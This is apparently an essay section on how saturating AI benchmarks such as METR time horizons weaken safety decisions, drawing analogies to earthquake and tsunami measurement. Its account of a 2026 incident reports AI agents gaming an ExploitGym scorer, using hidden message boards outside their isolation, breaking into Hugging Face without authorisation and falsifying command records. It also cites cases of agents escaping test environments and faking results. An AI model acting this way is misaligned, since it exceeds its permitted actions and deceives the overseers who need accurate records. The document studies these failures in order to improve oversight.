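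METR has itself used the time horizon to judge safety. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR extrapolated the horizon six months ahead, assuming a deliberately high growth rate, and concluded that further development would pose a low risk if trends held. It also studied the model's written reasoning and relied on assurances from OpenAI, and it warned that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

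The same calculation is much less useful for a model at the ceiling. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 in six months. Applying that factor to the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, gives a range of 24 to 156 hours, or three working days to almost four working weeks.

That range matters because of the danger levels METR has suggested. A ceiling interferes with a decision only if it is lower than the reading that should trigger the decision. According to the 2025 essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, METR thought that automating much of AI research might require a horizon of tens of hours, and that causing a catastrophe might require one month. METR's suite became unreliable at 16 hours, below both levels. The dosimeters at Chernobyl, by contrast, could measure far beyond the level at which the authorities had to sound a siren in Pripyat.

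Some laws use a quantity that does not saturate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This count has no upper limit, but it measures training computation rather than ability. If a better training method produces the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a model trained that way may stay below the threshold.

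The table shows what happens to each kind of decision when its measure runs out.

| Decision | What it depends on | When the measure runs out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Evidence that rules the level out | OpenAI has sometimes assumed the higher level |
| Anthropic's ASL-4, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests of research ability | Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers and did not assign the level |
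| METR's judgement of future risk | A time horizon, extrapolated six months | The result covers too wide a range to be reassuring |
| Rules that name particular benchmarks | Scores on those benchmarks | The rule stays out of date until someone revises it |
| The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | Computation used in training | It does not run out, but can miss an efficient model |

The third premise is therefore partly true, but not every response will necessarily be late. A developer may act too early if it assumes the worst when its tests fail, or too late if it treats the lack of a clear result as permission to continue. For earthquakes, Japan's 2013 tsunami rules specify in advance what to assume when measurements are inadequate.

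### AI has no seismic moment

Seismologists can say how far off the first magnitude for Sumatra was because they could later estimate the fault's area and slip. AI has no agreed physical quantity of this kind. Human working time is a possible substitute, but *The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions whether time measures difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard.

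Even within METR's tasks, multiplying the time a human needs by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

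The ceiling remains despite this objection, but the objection means that nobody can say how large the error is. An earthquake of moment magnitude 9.0 has about 45 times the seismic moment of a 7.9. Nobody can give a comparable figure for Mythos Preview, because the "true value" depends on which longer tasks METR might have chosen.

### Scores can also be too high

Unlike JMA's fast magnitude for a great earthquake, an AI score can be wrong in either direction, because contamination can inflate it.

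*The "Length" of "Horizons"* gives a broader reason to expect inflated scores. Benchmarks use tasks with known solutions, which are also the easiest to train a model on. For most important problems in science and business, nobody knows beforehand what a correct solution looks like. METR's November results are consistent with this. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that trial-and-error training has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

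The two errors do not cancel out, because they affect different predictions. Suppose a model could complete 100-hour programming tasks, but the longest task in its test took 16 hours. A security official relying on the test would underestimate how much software the model could write for an attack. If the same model failed at two-hour tasks that needed judgement, an employer relying on the same score would overestimate its value in the office.

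For this reason, a forecaster cannot raise every high AI score the way JMA can raise a doubtful magnitude. This is the strongest objection to the comparison. It is weaker for hacking, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked, which makes the task close to what developers train models to do.

### Months instead of minutes

A tsunami can reach the coast half an hour after the earthquake, but AI models improve over months, which gives researchers time to write harder tests. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can help researchers develop new benchmarks faster.

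*The Benchmark Ceiling* is less optimistic. The hardest benchmark questions come from a few experts, whose time is scarce and expensive, and hiring more ordinary annotators does not replace them. Each new generation of models uses up some of the experts' questions.

METR warned on 8 May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, and it published a suite with longer tasks 196 days later, on 20 November. If horizons doubled every four months, they roughly tripled during that delay. In 2011, JMA took 25 minutes to issue its first higher forecast, but the earthquake had stopped growing by then.

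METR's tracker also listed the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon. A single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. These gaps are less misleading than a low number would be, because METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

The delay did not always prevent a response. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at its highest cybersecurity level in September, more than two months before METR's new suite appeared. Slow growth therefore makes the argument's conclusion less likely to hold than for a tsunami, if someone uses the extra time.

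### The break-in at Hugging Face

JMA's buoys helped because they measured the sea directly, without relying on the magnitude estimate. Observing what AI agents do outside tests might help in the same way. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

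OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, so even a perfect agent that followed the rules could score only 60–70%. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject such answers, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built that check. The benchmark could therefore have understated an honest agent's ability and overstated a dishonest one's.

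OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by the following afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. They were mainly looking for information about how the scoring program worked, and their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

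The investigation revealed much that tests had missed, mainly for reasons other than saturation. A model had completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack in April, so there was already evidence that AI could break into a network. ExploitGym was meant to measure agents working alone, but the agents worked together and reached milestones that, according to Wijk and colleagues, even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached separately. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

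The tests did not cover this cooperation or whether agents would attack a real company without permission, and harder tasks for isolated agents would not have measured either. Similarly, an earthquake's magnitude is a poor predictor of a tsunami caused by an undersea landslide.

A higher score would probably not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI already intended to isolate the agents, but the isolation failed because of the shared software store. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the public had little chance of seeing a score for it.

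The investigation also came too late to serve as a warning, since the report appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in. Earlier signs were closer to what the buoys had provided. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, according to a later OpenAI presentation, and on 26 June some gained administrator access to the software store. If someone had recognised the danger that day, OpenAI would have had about two weeks to act.

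Unlike a wave measured by a buoy, an agent can also tamper with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had run one command while the record showed another. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

There was also too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Its summaries contained errors and often repeated the agents' own view of events as fact. Evidence from inside a company can be ambiguous even without tampering. In its study of Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

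METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically, and it wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

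A regular count of incidents could reveal a growing problem after a test has saturated, but researchers would need to know how much work the agents had done, since heavier use alone produces more incidents. The count could also saturate if newer agents become better at hiding what they do, because the number recorded may then level off while the true number keeps rising.
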